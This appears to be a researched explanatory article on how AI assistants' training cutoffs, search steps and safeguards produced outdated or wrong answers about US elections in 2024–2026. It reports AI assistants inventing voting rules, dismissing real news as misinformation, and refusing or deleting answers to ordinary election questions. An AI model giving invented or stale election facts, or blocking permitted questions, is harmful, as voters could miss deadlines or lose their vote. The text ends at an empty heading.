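# Knowledge cutoffs and out-of-date answers from AI assistants during election campaigns

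## Why a model's knowledge stops and how search adds to it

Voters have begun to ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok when to register, where to vote and who is on the ballot. About half of American adults used AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to a Pew Research Center survey of June 2026. States United, a US nonprofit, cites the survey in *AI and Elections* (2026), its test of two such assistants.

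An AI assistant is the product a voter uses. It combines a language model, which is a trained network that produces text by predicting what comes next, with its developer's instructions, search tools and safeguards. The campaign continues after the model's training ends. Candidates withdraw, courts and legislatures move deadlines, counties close polling places, and officials count votes. An answer that was once true, or was the best guess when training ended, becomes a stale answer when an assistant presents it as current. Web search is the usual remedy, but it introduces other errors.

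### The months between cutoff and use

Developers train a model on a very large body of text, which contains little or nothing from after a date called the training cutoff. Model memory is whatever the model can state from training alone. Nobody can correct this memory line by line, because it is stored in the network's numerical weights, and further training on new text can damage what the model learned earlier. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, give this as one reason why developers rarely make major updates between releases.

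A model is already out of date when it is released. According to dates compiled by the trade publication TechTarget, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, a gap of eighteen months. For GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, the gap was about seven months. The gap keeps growing over the many months that people use the model after its release.

Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race on 21 July 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page gives the model's cutoff as 1 October 2023, which was 294 days earlier and before any of the 2024 primaries. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of April 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another model in use that summer. That was still about three months before the withdrawal, so neither model's training data could include it.

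Newer models have the same problem, but with later cutoffs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page describes the model as the company's most capable and gives its cutoff as 30 April 2026, just over six months before the midterm elections of 3 November.

### Why the practical cutoff can be earlier than the stated one

Counting from a model's published cutoff date is unreliable because its knowledge is not equally complete up to that date for every subject. *Dated Data* (2024) showed this by distinguishing a model's reported cutoff from its effective cutoff for a given source of text. It gave the example of someone who asks for tax advice from a model with a reported cutoff of 2023 but whose knowledge of the tax code effectively stops in 2022. The two cutoffs differ because of how developers assemble training text. A web crawl from one year contains many pages from earlier years, and imperfect removal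 of duplicates leaves several old versions of a document in the data, where they can outweigh the newest one.

Pęzik and colleagues measured the effect by questioning models about past news events. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025, checked them by hand and kept 1,713 about unpredictable events, roughly seven for each week. They put these to several dozen models without search and used a statistical method to find the dates at which answer quality dropped sharply. They also asked each model for its cutoff.

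| Model | Cutoff stated by developer | Measured drop or drops | Cutoff stated by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2023, March 2024 | September 2022 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | April 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | March 2024, June 2024 | July 2024 |
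| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |

GPT-4o's dates agree, so the 294 days above are about right. The other models' stated dates are later than they should be, by varying amounts. Claude Sonnet 4 has a partial cutoff. On a scale from 0 to 2, its answers averaged 1.25 for events up to early 2023, 0.93 for the next 22 months and 0.05 after that. The last column suggests that a voter will not learn much by asking an assistant how recent its information is.

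Models differ in how often they decline questions that fall past their cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions that came after its last measured drop, while gpt-oss-120b declined 32% and Google's small Gemma 3 4B declined 13%. Low rates are worrying for voters because a model that does not decline will produce some name or date.

Developers have started to document this unevenness. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* separates a "training data cutoff" from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, those dates are July 2025 and January 2025 respectively. Anthropic's 2026 *Models overview* keeps the distinction, although the two dates are now the same for one of the models it lists. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* model card gives a cutoff of March 2026 but adds that knowledge in some domains may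 stop at January 2025. If the 2026 primaries fall within those domains, the model's knowledge of them may stop fourteen months before the stated cutoff.

### Why a model may not know today's date

A model has no built-in way to tell the date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used two methods to find the year that models take as the present. They asked the models directly, and they also gave them openings such as "In 2022 there" and recorded whether the next word was a past form ("was") or a present or future one ("is", "will"). The year at which past forms stop predominating is the present that the model's grammar implies.

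Across 13 base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, the year implied by verb tense differed from the training cutoff by ten months on average. When asked for the year, models with that further training also gave one close to the end of their training data. Writing a different year into the model's instructions changed the year it gave in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by its verb tense in only 1.7%.

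These were fairly small open models, and the figures may not carry over to commercial assistants. If they do even in part, an assistant can have today's date in its instructions, repeat it correctly, and still treat "the next primary" as one held in the year its training ended. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) reports a similar problem. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, about news from November 2025. In 79 cases it declined to answer after an apparent search, and in 31 of those the reason it gave mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date. The researchers suspect that their software lost the search results before they reached the model, which would have left it with a date later than anything in its training.

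### From the question to a cited answer

Search grounding means having the assistant search the web and base its answer on the pages it finds. This takes several steps, and each can go wrong. The assistant decides whether to search, writes a query, gets results from the search tool's index, ranks them, reads some of the pages, resolves any conflict between those pages and what it learned in training, and writes an answer with citations.

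In most products, the model decides whether to search. *FreshLLMs* (Vu et al., 2024) argued for search, and Pathirage and Srijomkwan cite it as evidence that search helps most with rare and fast-changing facts. It is unclear whether models can recognise such facts. Pathirage and Srijomkwan gave five commercial models 200 questions on news from after their cutoffs and 200 on general knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of the news questions and 1% of the others, which is close to ideal. Mistral Small searched on 20% of the news questions, and on another 47% it chose the option "not enough information" without searching.

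The wording of a question strongly affected whether the models searched. When a news question contained a year or a word like "recent" or "current", GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched 98–99% of the time. Without such a cue they searched 77–82% of the time, and Mistral Small's rate fell from 34% to 2%. "Where do I vote?" and "Who is running for governor?" contain no such cue, although both are about the present. The study was small, with one run per question and unreliable search records for two of the five models. Most of the models were also told to search only for current or obscure facts, but GPT-5 mini was not, because of a programming error. Even so, the effect of wording is too large to attribute to chance. When a model skips a search it needs, the voter gets an out-of-date answer or an unnecessary refusal.

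Suppose the model does search. It then rewrites the voter's question as one or more queries, and *Web search in Latin America* (2026) notes that this is a departure from ordinary search engines, which match the user's own keywords. A rewritten query can lose the part that mattered. A voter who names a county and asks about the August primary may get results for the whole state, or for the general election. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, a paper whose current version reports tests from August 2026, examined cases in which a model had searched and still answered wrongly about a fact that had changed since its cutoff. For GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a bad query accounted for 39–45% of these failures. (Kale's shares for a fourth model, GPT-5, add up to 107%, so they are better left out.)

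Even a good query can only return what the search index holds. Assistants often search the web through a search engine's developer interface instead of indexing it themselves. Index lag is the delay between a change in the world and its appearance in the pages that a search tool returns. It arises partly because somebody has to update a page and partly because the search engine has to fetch that page again. States United blames this lag for much of the trouble assistants have with questions about candidates, since a system that retrieves pages periodically will fall behind filings that arrive daily.

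Some gaps in the index remain even after waiting. A data void is a subject or period with few reliable pages, so unreliable ones fill the search results. Data voids are likely for a county race that no newspaper covers and in the first hours after a sudden event. *Web search in Latin America* found that language models use less local and less diverse news than search engines do, which would tend to make local voids worse.

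Ranking decides which of the available pages the model reads. Assistants can reorder the list they receive by their own criteria, such as a preference for trusted domains. Ranking fails when it puts an old or weak page above the current official one. In Kale's sample, poor or outdated sources caused 40–48% of the same three models' failures, about as many as bad queries did. Of the 3,481 links States United counted in assistants' answers to election questions in early 2026, 41.5% led to state and local government sites and 12.3% to Wikipedia, whose entries on deadlines and candidates can lag behind the official record.

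Search can make answers less accurate when it returns outdated pages. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark for outdated information in retrieved text, compared models' answers when a search had returned relevant passages, outdated ones, both or neither. Adding outdated passages to relevant ones lowered accuracy substantially. Outdated passages alone were worse than no relevant passages, because models confidently gave wrong answers. Election sites have many outdated pages. For example, a clerk's notice for the 2024 primary may match a question about the 2026 primary in office, county and wording, but give a date from two years earlier.

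A page found by search can also conflict with the model's memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this from conflicts between pages and from contradictions within the memory, which show up when rewording a question changes the answer. Whether the model follows the page or its memory depends heavily on the page. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) collects earlier measurements that seem to contradict each other, and attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. When Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced a name in a passage with another, models still answered from memory 47% of the time. When Xie and colleagues (2024) supplied a fluent passage that supported the new answer, models followed the passage 96% of the time.

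During an election, a clear and current page will usually override a model's outdated memory, but a plausible falsehood can also override a correct memory. In a study by Sun and colleagues (2025) that the same paper reports, GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of questions correctly when its own knowledge was enough, but only 33.7% when the text it was given contained a highly plausible contradiction. How firmly a model holds a fact probably matters too. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) expects models to be much more certain of popular facts than of obscure ones, and the name of a president seeking re-election is among the most popular political facts. *Task Matters* (2025) concludes that always following the page and always trusting memory can both do harm.

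Last, the model writes the answer and attaches its sources. Kale found that models misreported evidence they had retrieved in 11–16% of the failures, which makes writing the answer the most dependable part of the process. The citations are less reliable. States United cites a study of general rather than election questions, commissioned by The New York Times in early 2026, in which 37–56% of the answers in Google's AI Overviews, depending on the model, named sources that did not support them. Few readers will catch such a mismatch, since users of an assistant click on links less often than users of a search engine and may not notice the sources at all. Readers also can't rely on the answer's tone to spot errors. On questions about settled facts, the gap between GPT-5 mini's stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.10 to 0.27 when Kale switched search on, and every other model in the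 test also became overconfident.

### How the errors add up

A short formula ties these steps together:

error rate = (1 − s)·m + s·r

Here s is the share of questions on which the assistant searches, m is the error rate when it answers from memory, and r is the error rate after a search. In an invented example, an assistant searches on 90% of questions about facts that have changed since its cutoff (s = 0.9). It is always wrong about them from memory (m = 1) and wrong 6% of the time after a search (r = 0.06). Its overall error rate is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.154, or 15.4%, and 10 of those 15.4 points come from the questions it did not search. Halving r would lower the overall rate only to 12.7%, while raising s to 0.98 would lower it to 7.9%.

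Kale's test provides real values. Kale put 288 questions to four models through their developers' interfaces, with search available, about posts and offices whose holders had changed since the models' cutoffs. When the models didn't search, they got every question wrong, so m was indeed 1. The other values can be calculated from the published search rates and accuracies.

| Model | Searched (s) | Error points from unsearched questions | Error points from searched questions | Total error | Error after a search (r) |
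|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 12.5 | 19.1 | 31.6% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 7.9 | 20.7 | 28.6% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 9.0 | 30.2 | 39.2% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 6.1 | 27.7 | 33.8% | 30% |

These models searched about as often as the imaginary assistant, but most of their errors came after a search, the reverse of the invented case. r is therefore worth knowing before deciding what to repair. Part of r seems to depend on the search arrangement rather than the model. When Kale sent every question to Google's search interface and gave the same models a summary of the top two results, total error fell to 9–15%. Kale cautions that this compares two whole set-ups, so it does not isolate the quality of the search. The test also allowed at most two searches per question and counted only answers that matched an accepted form.

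Searching can lead a model to a wrong answer when its memory would have been right. On older facts in Kale's test, searching turned between 22 and 33 correct answers per model into wrong ones, though it corrected roughly ten times as many. In the formula, search helps only where r is lower than m, and m depends on the kind of fact the voter asks about.

### Which election facts change, and who publishes them

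States run American elections together with county and municipal clerks, so no single office publishes all the information about them. As States United points out, the officials who enforce a registration deadline also tell voters about it, so a new date appears on those officials' site first. News sites, encyclopedias and advocacy groups copy from these offices with varying delays.

| Kind of fact | How fast it changes | Who publishes it first | What memory and search can offer |
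|---|---|---|---|
| Voting law, such as ID rules and registration methods | Over months or years, with occasional late court rulings | Legislatures, courts and state election offices | Memory is often right and blind to the latest change |
| Candidate lists | Daily during filing, then with each withdrawal | State election offices, in their filing records | Memory is mostly useless; index lag leaves lists incomplete |
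| Polling places | From one election to the next, sometimes close to the day | County and municipal offices, through lookup tools | The answer depends on the voter's address, which a general search lacks |
| Vote counts | By the minute on election night, then over days until certification | Local and state election offices | Memory has nothing; a page an hour old can be wrong |

For voting law, m may be low enough that a search adds little, except when the law has just changed, which is when voters most need to hear about it. For vote counts, m is 1 by definition. Questions about polling places call for a referral to an official source, in this case the state's lookup tool. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) divides its survey questions in a similar way, into those whose answers should stay the same and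 those whose answers change with events.

### Why an API test can differ from what a voter sees

Researchers often query a model through its API, the interface developers use to build it into their own software. These tests are cheap to repeat thousands of times, and OpenAI lets customers fix a dated version of a model so that its behaviour stays the same. Voters instead use an app or website, which may differ from the API in several ways.

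A chat product and an API may use different versions of a model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o* page describes the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT and prices it separately from GPT-4o, though both have the same cutoff. The instructions usually differ as well. Anthropic (2026) publishes some test results for both the bare API and its own site, claude.ai, which adds standing instructions. On political even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 86.2% through the API and 95.7% on the site. In long simulated conversations designed to draw out election abuse, Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved appropriately throughout 93% of conversations on the API and 87% on the site. These results show that a product's instructions can move a result in either direction, though neither test measures whether a date or a candidate's name is current.

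Search is likely to matter more for stale answers. When testing a model through an API, the tester chooses whether it can search and with which tool. Cen and colleagues left some of their twelve models offline and connected others to the web with third-party software that ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude would not have had. Pathirage and Srijomkwan used the developers' own search tools but capped some answers at 100 tokens, a few sentences at most.

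Tests of the consumer product avoid these problems, but the product can change during the test. States United was collecting answers from Google's AI summaries when, around 2 February 2026, Google began replacing them with lists of links for many election questions. A product test measures the whole sum, rather than only m as an API test without search does, but the result applies to the version the company was running that day.

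## Polling places and voting rules in the tests of 2024

On 25 January 2024, the AI Democracy Projects ran one of the first public comparisons of AI models on election questions, at Columbia University in New York. The group is a collaboration between Proof News, a nonprofit news outlet, and a research lab at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. More than 40 people took part, including state and county election officials from both parties, AI researchers and journalists. Meta, whose model did badly, dismissed the results because the test used APIs.

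### How the officials rated the answers

Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024) report in *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* that their software sent each question to five models at once: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's Gemini Pro, Meta's Llama 2, and Mixtral from the French company Mistral. They mention no search tool, so the answers probably came only from the models' training. A voter might ask the same questions about registering, voting or vote counting, and most concerned places that the officials in the room knew well.

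Nine teams of two to six people read the answers on shared screens, checked them against their own knowledge and the web, and voted on each. An answer counted as inaccurate if more than half of those voting thought it contained misleading or untrue information. It counted as harmful if more than half thought, for example, that it interfered with a person's access to their rights.

The teams rated 130 answers, 26 from each model. Majorities judged 51% of them inaccurate, 40% harmful, 38% incomplete and 13% biased. GPT-4 was the most accurate, with five of its 26 answers (19%) judged inaccurate. Claude was wrong nearly half the time, and Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral were each wrong more than 60% of the time.

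With so few questions, a single answer changes a model's rate by almost four percentage points. GPT-4's lead is much larger than that, but the order of the three weakest models isn't meaningful. The raters could also see which model had written each answer, and the models always appeared in the same order. Tied votes didn't count as majorities, which lowered the rates. 63% of the answers were judged inaccurate by at least one rater.

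The 51% is a rate for whole answers, and the teams counted an answer as inaccurate if it contained even one false claim. This makes long answers more likely to be rated inaccurate. Suppose that each claim has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. An answer with one claim is fully correct 90% of the time, but an answer with six claims is fully correct only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Inaccurate answers were longer on average, and one rater praised GPT-4 for not going "on and on like the other four". Some of GPT-4's lead may therefore come from brevity, though a voter who reads a long answer is exposed to every mistake in it.

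All of these figures are for models released in 2023. Later tests, mostly of assistants that can search, produced different rates, although errors about voting rules continued into 2026.

### Old text, missing text or invention

The ratings record which answers were wrong but not why, though the history of each fact gives some indication. If a wrong answer was once true, the model probably learned it from old text. If it was never true, the model invented it, most likely because its training data contained little on the subject.

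One team asked where to vote in 19121, a ZIP code that covers a majority-Black neighbourhood in North Philadelphia. Gemini replied, "There is no voting precinct in the United States with the code 19121." The raters unanimously judged this harmful and raised concerns about voter suppression. Outdated training data can't explain the answer, because the residents' right to a polling place is not new. The wording suggests that the model treated the ZIP code as a precinct number. Its training data probably contained nothing that connected this ZIP code with polling places, and answering "I don't know" would have been much safer than claiming that there were none.

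When asked the same question about a ZIP code in Phoenix, Gemini gave a long list of outdated polling places, many outside the area. It also gave outdated information for a Los Angeles ZIP code. Both answers seem to rely on old information, but the addresses outside the Phoenix ZIP code would have been wrong in any year. Gemini answered inaccurately for six of the seven ZIP codes the teams tried.

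All five models gave inaccurate answers about how to register in Nevada, but the cause is harder to identify. Four of them gave a deadline weeks before the election, although Nevada has allowed voters to register on Election Day since 2019. Llama 2 did mention same-day registration but wrongly added that voters needed proof of residency, when a driver's licence or other ID is enough. Francisco Aguilar, Nevada's secretary of state, took part in the test and pointed out that anyone who relied on such an answer close to the election would not have voted.

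The training cutoff doesn't explain this error. OpenAI's *Models* page from February 2024 gives September 2021 as the end of the training data for the version of GPT-4 in the test, about two years after Nevada changed its rule. None of the companies answered Angwin and colleagues' question about cutoffs, but the other four models came out in 2023, so their cutoffs were almost certainly after 2019 too. The new rule should therefore have been in the training text. Older pages about Nevada may have outnumbered the newer ones, the effect that *Dated Data* describes, or the models may have repeated a rule common in other states, where registration closes weeks before an election. In either case, a later cutoff alone might not have fixed the answer.

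The Nevada answers also included made-up details. Mixtral gave a broken link and registration deadlines that seemed to the raters to have no basis. GPT-4 added that voters must not have been declared mentally incompetent by a court, which the panel also judged inaccurate.

ABC News' *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) quotes Llama 2's answer that Californians can vote by text message through a service named "Vote by Text". No such service exists, and no state allows voting by text.

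Search would have helped with some of these questions. None of the five models correctly stated that Texas bars voters from wearing campaign clothing such as a MAGA hat at the polls, although Angwin and colleagues say a simple Google search turns up the rule. All five models satisfied every rater on only one question, which was about claims that the 2020 election was stolen. The organisers suspected that developers had built specific safeguards for that subject. If so, the developers had not done the same for a question about registering to vote in Nevada.

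### Meta's objection to the January test

Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, called the analysis "meaningless" because Llama 2 is a model for developers, while the public would use Meta AI, the company's own assistant. He said that when Meta put the same questions to Meta AI, most of the answers referred users to resources from state election authorities. Google made the same point more mildly, noting that the testers had reached Gemini through a third-party service instead of its consumer app.

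The objection is correct that the test measured a rate for Llama 2, not for Meta AI, and Angwin and colleagues list this among their limitations. Meta's account also has some independent support. For the Las Vegas Review-Journal article *‘Scary’: Officials concerned for role AI can play in elections*, a reporter asked Meta AI about Nevada's registration deadline and got a working link to a federal page that directs voters to their state's election office.

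ChatGPT's consumer version also did somewhat better on Nevada than GPT-4 had through the API. It correctly answered that people regain the right to vote on release from prison, whereas GPT-4 had implied that they must first have their rights restored. On registration, it gave a deadline of 21 days before the election, then added that voters who missed it could still register at the polls on Election Day. The newspaper marked this answer wrong, but a voter who read all of it would have known that they could still register and vote.

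"Meaningless" is still too strong. Other companies built chatbots on Llama 2, including Perplexity Labs and Poe, and safeguards that existed only in Meta AI did not protect their users. Meta's guide for those developers made them responsible for assessing the risks of their applications and did not mention elections.

Meta AI did not refer every election question. Its safeguard covered questions about how to vote, but not the question of who was running. When the Las Vegas Review-Journal asked who was running for the US Senate in Nevada, the chatbot listed 14 names but left out Sam Brown, the Republican frontrunner. The Ballotpedia page it linked to did include him.

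The January test is good evidence of what these models could state from memory, but weak evidence of what voters saw in the companies' own apps.

### North Carolina's grace period in ChatGPT

In June 2024, CBS News tested ChatGPT as a consumer product by asking it practical questions about voting in four battleground states and a few questions about elections abroad. *ChatGPT gave incorrect answers to questions about how to vote* lists the questions it got wrong. The network gives no overall error rate, so the list shows the kinds of mistakes ChatGPT made but not how common they were.

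| Question | ChatGPT's first answer | Rule or fact in June 2024 | Answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline to mail a ballot in North Carolina | Postmark by Election Day, arrival up to three days later | Arrival by 7:30 pm on Election Day | Days later, right on two devices and wrong on a third |
| Deadline to mail a ballot in Pennsylvania | Postmark by 8 pm on Election Day, arrival by 5 pm that Friday | Arrival by 8 pm on Election Day | Right, hours later |
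| Requirements for an absentee ballot in Wisconsin | Seven items, with no mention of a witness | A witness must sign | Mentioned the witness, days later |
| Early voting in Michigan | Only through in-person absentee voting | At least nine days of early in-person voting | Not reported |
| ID for voting in the UK | Not required in England, Wales or Scotland | Photo ID required | Right, a few days later |
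| Date of the French parliamentary elections | 2027 | Snap election that summer | Not reported |

North Carolina is the clearest example of a stale answer because the old rule, the new rule and the date of the change are all documented. The state legislature unanimously approved a three-day grace period for mail ballots in 2009, according to WRAL's *Election integrity or voter suppression?*. The North Carolina State Board of Elections' *Some Election Results Will Be Reported Later Than Usual* (2024) explains that Section 35 of Session Law 2023-140 ended it. The legislature enacted that law over the governor's veto on 10 October 2023, and the primary of 5 March 2024 was the first election under it. ChatGPT's answer in June therefore correctly described the old rule, which had lasted fourteen years but no longer applied.

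CBS News doesn't name the model behind ChatGPT's answers, but it was probably GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Until May 2024 the free version ran on GPT-3.5 and had no web access, as 9to5Google reported at the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users* then announced that free users would get GPT-4o, which could draw on the web, for a limited number of messages. Beyond that limit they went back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI gives GPT-3.5 Turbo a cutoff of 1 September 2021, more than two years before the law changed, and GPT-4o a cutoff of 1 October 2023, nine days before the change. Neither model's training data could have covered the new law's passage, although GPT-4o's may have included news of the bill while it was being debated.

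This may also explain why the answer varied. When CBS News repeated the question days later, one computer and one phone gave the right deadline, while another phone still gave the old one. The correct answers may have come from GPT-4o after a web search, and the wrong one from GPT-3.5 or from GPT-4o without a search. The difference may also have been chance, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. CBS News's account doesn't include enough detail to tell which explanation is right. Two voters in the same household could have asked the same question on the same day and received different deadlines.

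Some other errors seem to have come from rules that lasted for only one election year. Pennsylvania's supreme court had ordered the same deadline that ChatGPT gave, but only for November 2020, during the pandemic. When CBS News asked again about absentee voting in North Carolina, ChatGPT gave one witness as the requirement. The state requires two witnesses or a notary, but it had accepted a single witness in 2020. News outlets wrote a great deal about mail voting that year, so these temporary rules probably take up a disproportionate share of the training text, and a model could easily present them as permanent.

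Voters who are given the wrong mail deadline can lose their vote even if they do everything else correctly. Common Cause, a group that campaigns on voting rights, cites state data showing that North Carolina rejected more than 1,125 absentee ballots for late arrival in the March 2024 primary. Nothing links those ballots to chatbots, but they show how many people missed the new deadline. Five days before the general election, the North Carolina State Board of Elections was still warning voters about the deadline in *Absentee Voters* (2024).

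Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini avoided these mistakes by declining to answer CBS News's questions, but their refusals did not help users find the correct deadlines. ChatGPT often advised users to check official sources, but it did not always show the banner for CanIVote.org, where OpenAI had promised in January to direct people with such questions.

### Why polling-place questions call for referral

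On 1 November 2024, four days before the presidential election, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, warned voters not to rely on chatbots. Her office had tested several with sample questions and found that they "frequently provided inaccurate information", according to NBC Miami's *AI chatbots aren't reliable for voting information, government officials warn* (2024). The warning included no error rate, so it can't be compared with the January figures, but it shows that officials were still finding wrong answers in the last days of the campaign.

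Newsday describes one of these answers, in which a chatbot stated that a voter in Kings County (Brooklyn) could use any early-voting site in the county. That is the rule in the rest of New York State, but New York City assigns each voter to particular sites near home. The chatbot could have made this error without using outdated text or inventing a rule, since it gave the state's general rule and missed the city's exception.

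A voter's polling place is about the hardest election fact for an assistant to give. An election office uses the voter's address to find the precinct, then looks up the site that serves that precinct in that election. The January question supplied only a ZIP code, which is not enough to identify the precinct because one ZIP code can contain many. The site for a precinct can also change from one election to the next, so a model is likely to have learned an old list of polling places or none at all.

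Web search corrects outdated polling places less easily than outdated deadlines. The new North Carolina rule was stated in a sentence on a public page, which a search tool could find and a model could repeat. A voter's polling place usually appears only after the voter enters personal details into an official lookup tool. A web search can find the tool but can't fill it in, and any list of addresses it finds may date from an earlier election.

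Referring voters to a lookup tool avoids the problem because the assistant needs to know only which state or county the voter lives in. The tool's web address changes much less often than the polling places listed in it. One link serves every voter in a state, so a developer can check all fifty by hand before an election, which would be impossible for every precinct's polling place. New York's tool lets voters search under their own name for both their early-voting and Election Day sites, which would have answered the Brooklyn question.

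In January 2024, GPT-4 declined to list polling places and linked to official resources instead. Raters found its answers to the ZIP code questions consistently accurate, but its answer for Los Angeles did not mention the new vote centres where any voter in the area could go.

Other models gave useless referrals. Mixtral supplied the wrong email address for the Los Angeles registrar, Llama 2 wrongly suggested that voters would find the polling place on their registration card, and Claude recommended looking around the neighbourhood for election signs. Referrals also have to be correct, but getting them right is much easier than answering the question directly.

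## Biden's withdrawal in July 2024

Joe Biden left the presidential race on Sunday 21 July 2024, at the end of eight days in which a gunman shot at Donald Trump, Trump chose a running mate and Biden caught the coronavirus. The Washington Post's *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots* (2024) reports how the main AI assistants answered questions about these events as the news broke. The first web pages about a candidate's withdrawal are minutes old, whereas North Carolina's new mail deadline rule was eight months old when CBS News asked ChatGPT about it. No model in use that week in July could have learned of the events in training, so a correct answer had to come from a search or another live source.

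### The assistants' answers from 13 to 21 July

The newspaper's reporters tested OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity, a search engine that answers in sentences. They published no error rates and described only some of the answers, so readers can't use the test to rank the assistants. The reporters did record what several assistants told users within hours of an event, which they could not have done by testing weeks later.

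A gunman shot at Trump on Saturday 13 July, at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. Hours later, ChatGPT called rumours of an assassination attempt misinformation, and Meta AI said it had no recent or credible information about one. Reporters asked Perplexity, "Was Trump shot?" It answered that "there are no reports of Trump or anyone else being shot or injured", but the same answer also gave accurate information about the incident and linked to its sources. Later in the day it answered correctly.

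On Monday 15 July, Trump named J.D. Vance as his running mate. Meta AI wrote an accurate answer naming Vance, then quickly deleted it and showed a message thanking the user for asking, with a link to voting information. On Wednesday 17 July, Biden tested positive for the coronavirus. Perplexity said he did not have it and added that the health of public figures can change rapidly. The reporters say that assistants generally struggled with both events but give no further examples.

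Biden announced his withdrawal in a letter on X at 1:46 pm Eastern time on 21 July, according to the journalism institute Poynter. In the next hour, the reporters asked the assistants whether he had dropped out and who was running for president. Almost all the assistants answered no to the first question or declined to answer it. Most, including Perplexity, still named Biden in reply to the second.

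Copilot did better on the direct question, which it answered correctly almost at once, but when asked who was running, it replied, "Looks like I can't respond to this topic." Gemini answered political questions with a standard reply that it couldn't help with elections and political figures, followed by a link to Google Search. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, did not usually appear for breaking news, so people who searched Google saw ordinary news links, which were probably more useful in that first hour than most of the assistants.

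### Correct answers that turned wrong again

Immediately after the announcement, ChatGPT answered that Biden was still running, and an hour later it had the correct information. But BGR, a technology site, got the wrong answer again "a full 24 hours" after Biden's letter appeared, on the afternoon of 22 July or soon afterwards. BGR's article is undated, but its writer collected the answers "yesterday and today", so it probably dates from 22 or 23 July. At least a week after Trump was shot, ChatGPT also told BGR that nobody had shot him.

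A Wall Street Journal article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, reports another answer, from 15 July. Across the three tests, ChatGPT alternated between answers.

| Event | Time since the event | ChatGPT's answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting | Five hours | There was no assassination attempt | The Washington Post |
| Shooting | Next day | Correct, with advice to check other sources | The Washington Post |
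| Shooting | Two days | Correct, with a link to a fact-checking site | AI Incident Database |
| Shooting | A week or more | Trump has not been shot | BGR |
| Withdrawal | Minutes | Biden is still running | The Washington Post |
| Withdrawal | An hour | Correct | The Washington Post |
| Withdrawal | A day | Biden is still running | BGR |

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Post that ChatGPT was not a real-time product and that the time it took to update could vary. Slow updating explains why correct answers came late but not why wrong ones returned, because a search index that has picked up such a major story is unlikely to lose it within a week. BGR theorized that chatbots copy existing text and can't copy facts that are still changing, which would explain the wrong answers but not the correct ones in between.

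More likely, ChatGPT searched the web for some of these questions and answered others from memory, as it may have done with North Carolina's mail deadline. BGR's writer, who asked about several events, may have run out of free messages with web access, or ChatGPT may have had access and not used it. BGR doesn't name the version, so it's unclear which happened.

On 1 August, eleven days after Biden withdrew, Zelly Martin, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, asked Meta AI who the Democratic nominee was. It named Biden as the presumptive nominee. Širovnik (2024) reported the test for the fact-checking organisation Logically Facts.

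### Four causes of the wrong answers

At least four different faults produced these answers, and fixing one would not have fixed the others.

The answers BGR received are the clearest examples of an assistant answering without searching. By then, news outlets everywhere had covered both events, and ChatGPT had already reported both correctly to other testers. A faster search index would not have helped, because the assistant didn't consult it.

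Index lag is the best explanation for Perplexity's first answer about the shooting. Perplexity had evidently searched, since it described the incident and linked to sources. The pages it found probably predated confirmation that Trump had been hit, and newer pages allowed it to correct the answer within the day. Lag may also explain why it listed Biden as a candidate on 21 July. Ranking could explain this too, because Biden had been running since April 2023 and pages naming him as a candidate vastly outnumbered the first reports of his withdrawal. But lag can only partly excuse the outdated answers, since Copilot's quick answer shows that at least one assistant had a live source that carried the news almost immediately.

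A block on political topics caused the third kind of failure. Meta AI had already written Vance's name when a safeguard removed it, so neither its memory nor its search was at fault. Copilot's block oddly let through a question about news that was minutes old but stopped a much more ordinary question about who was running. Microsoft said it was redirecting election questions to Bing as a precaution, and Google had announced its own restrictions late the previous year, so these refusals were company policy.

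The fourth fault is treating a lack of information about an event as evidence that it did not happen. ChatGPT's first answer about the shooting described reports of it as false because the model had no record of the event. This fault occurs only when one of the first two has already occurred, because an assistant that finds a clear news report has the information it needs.

### When an assistant calls real news misinformation

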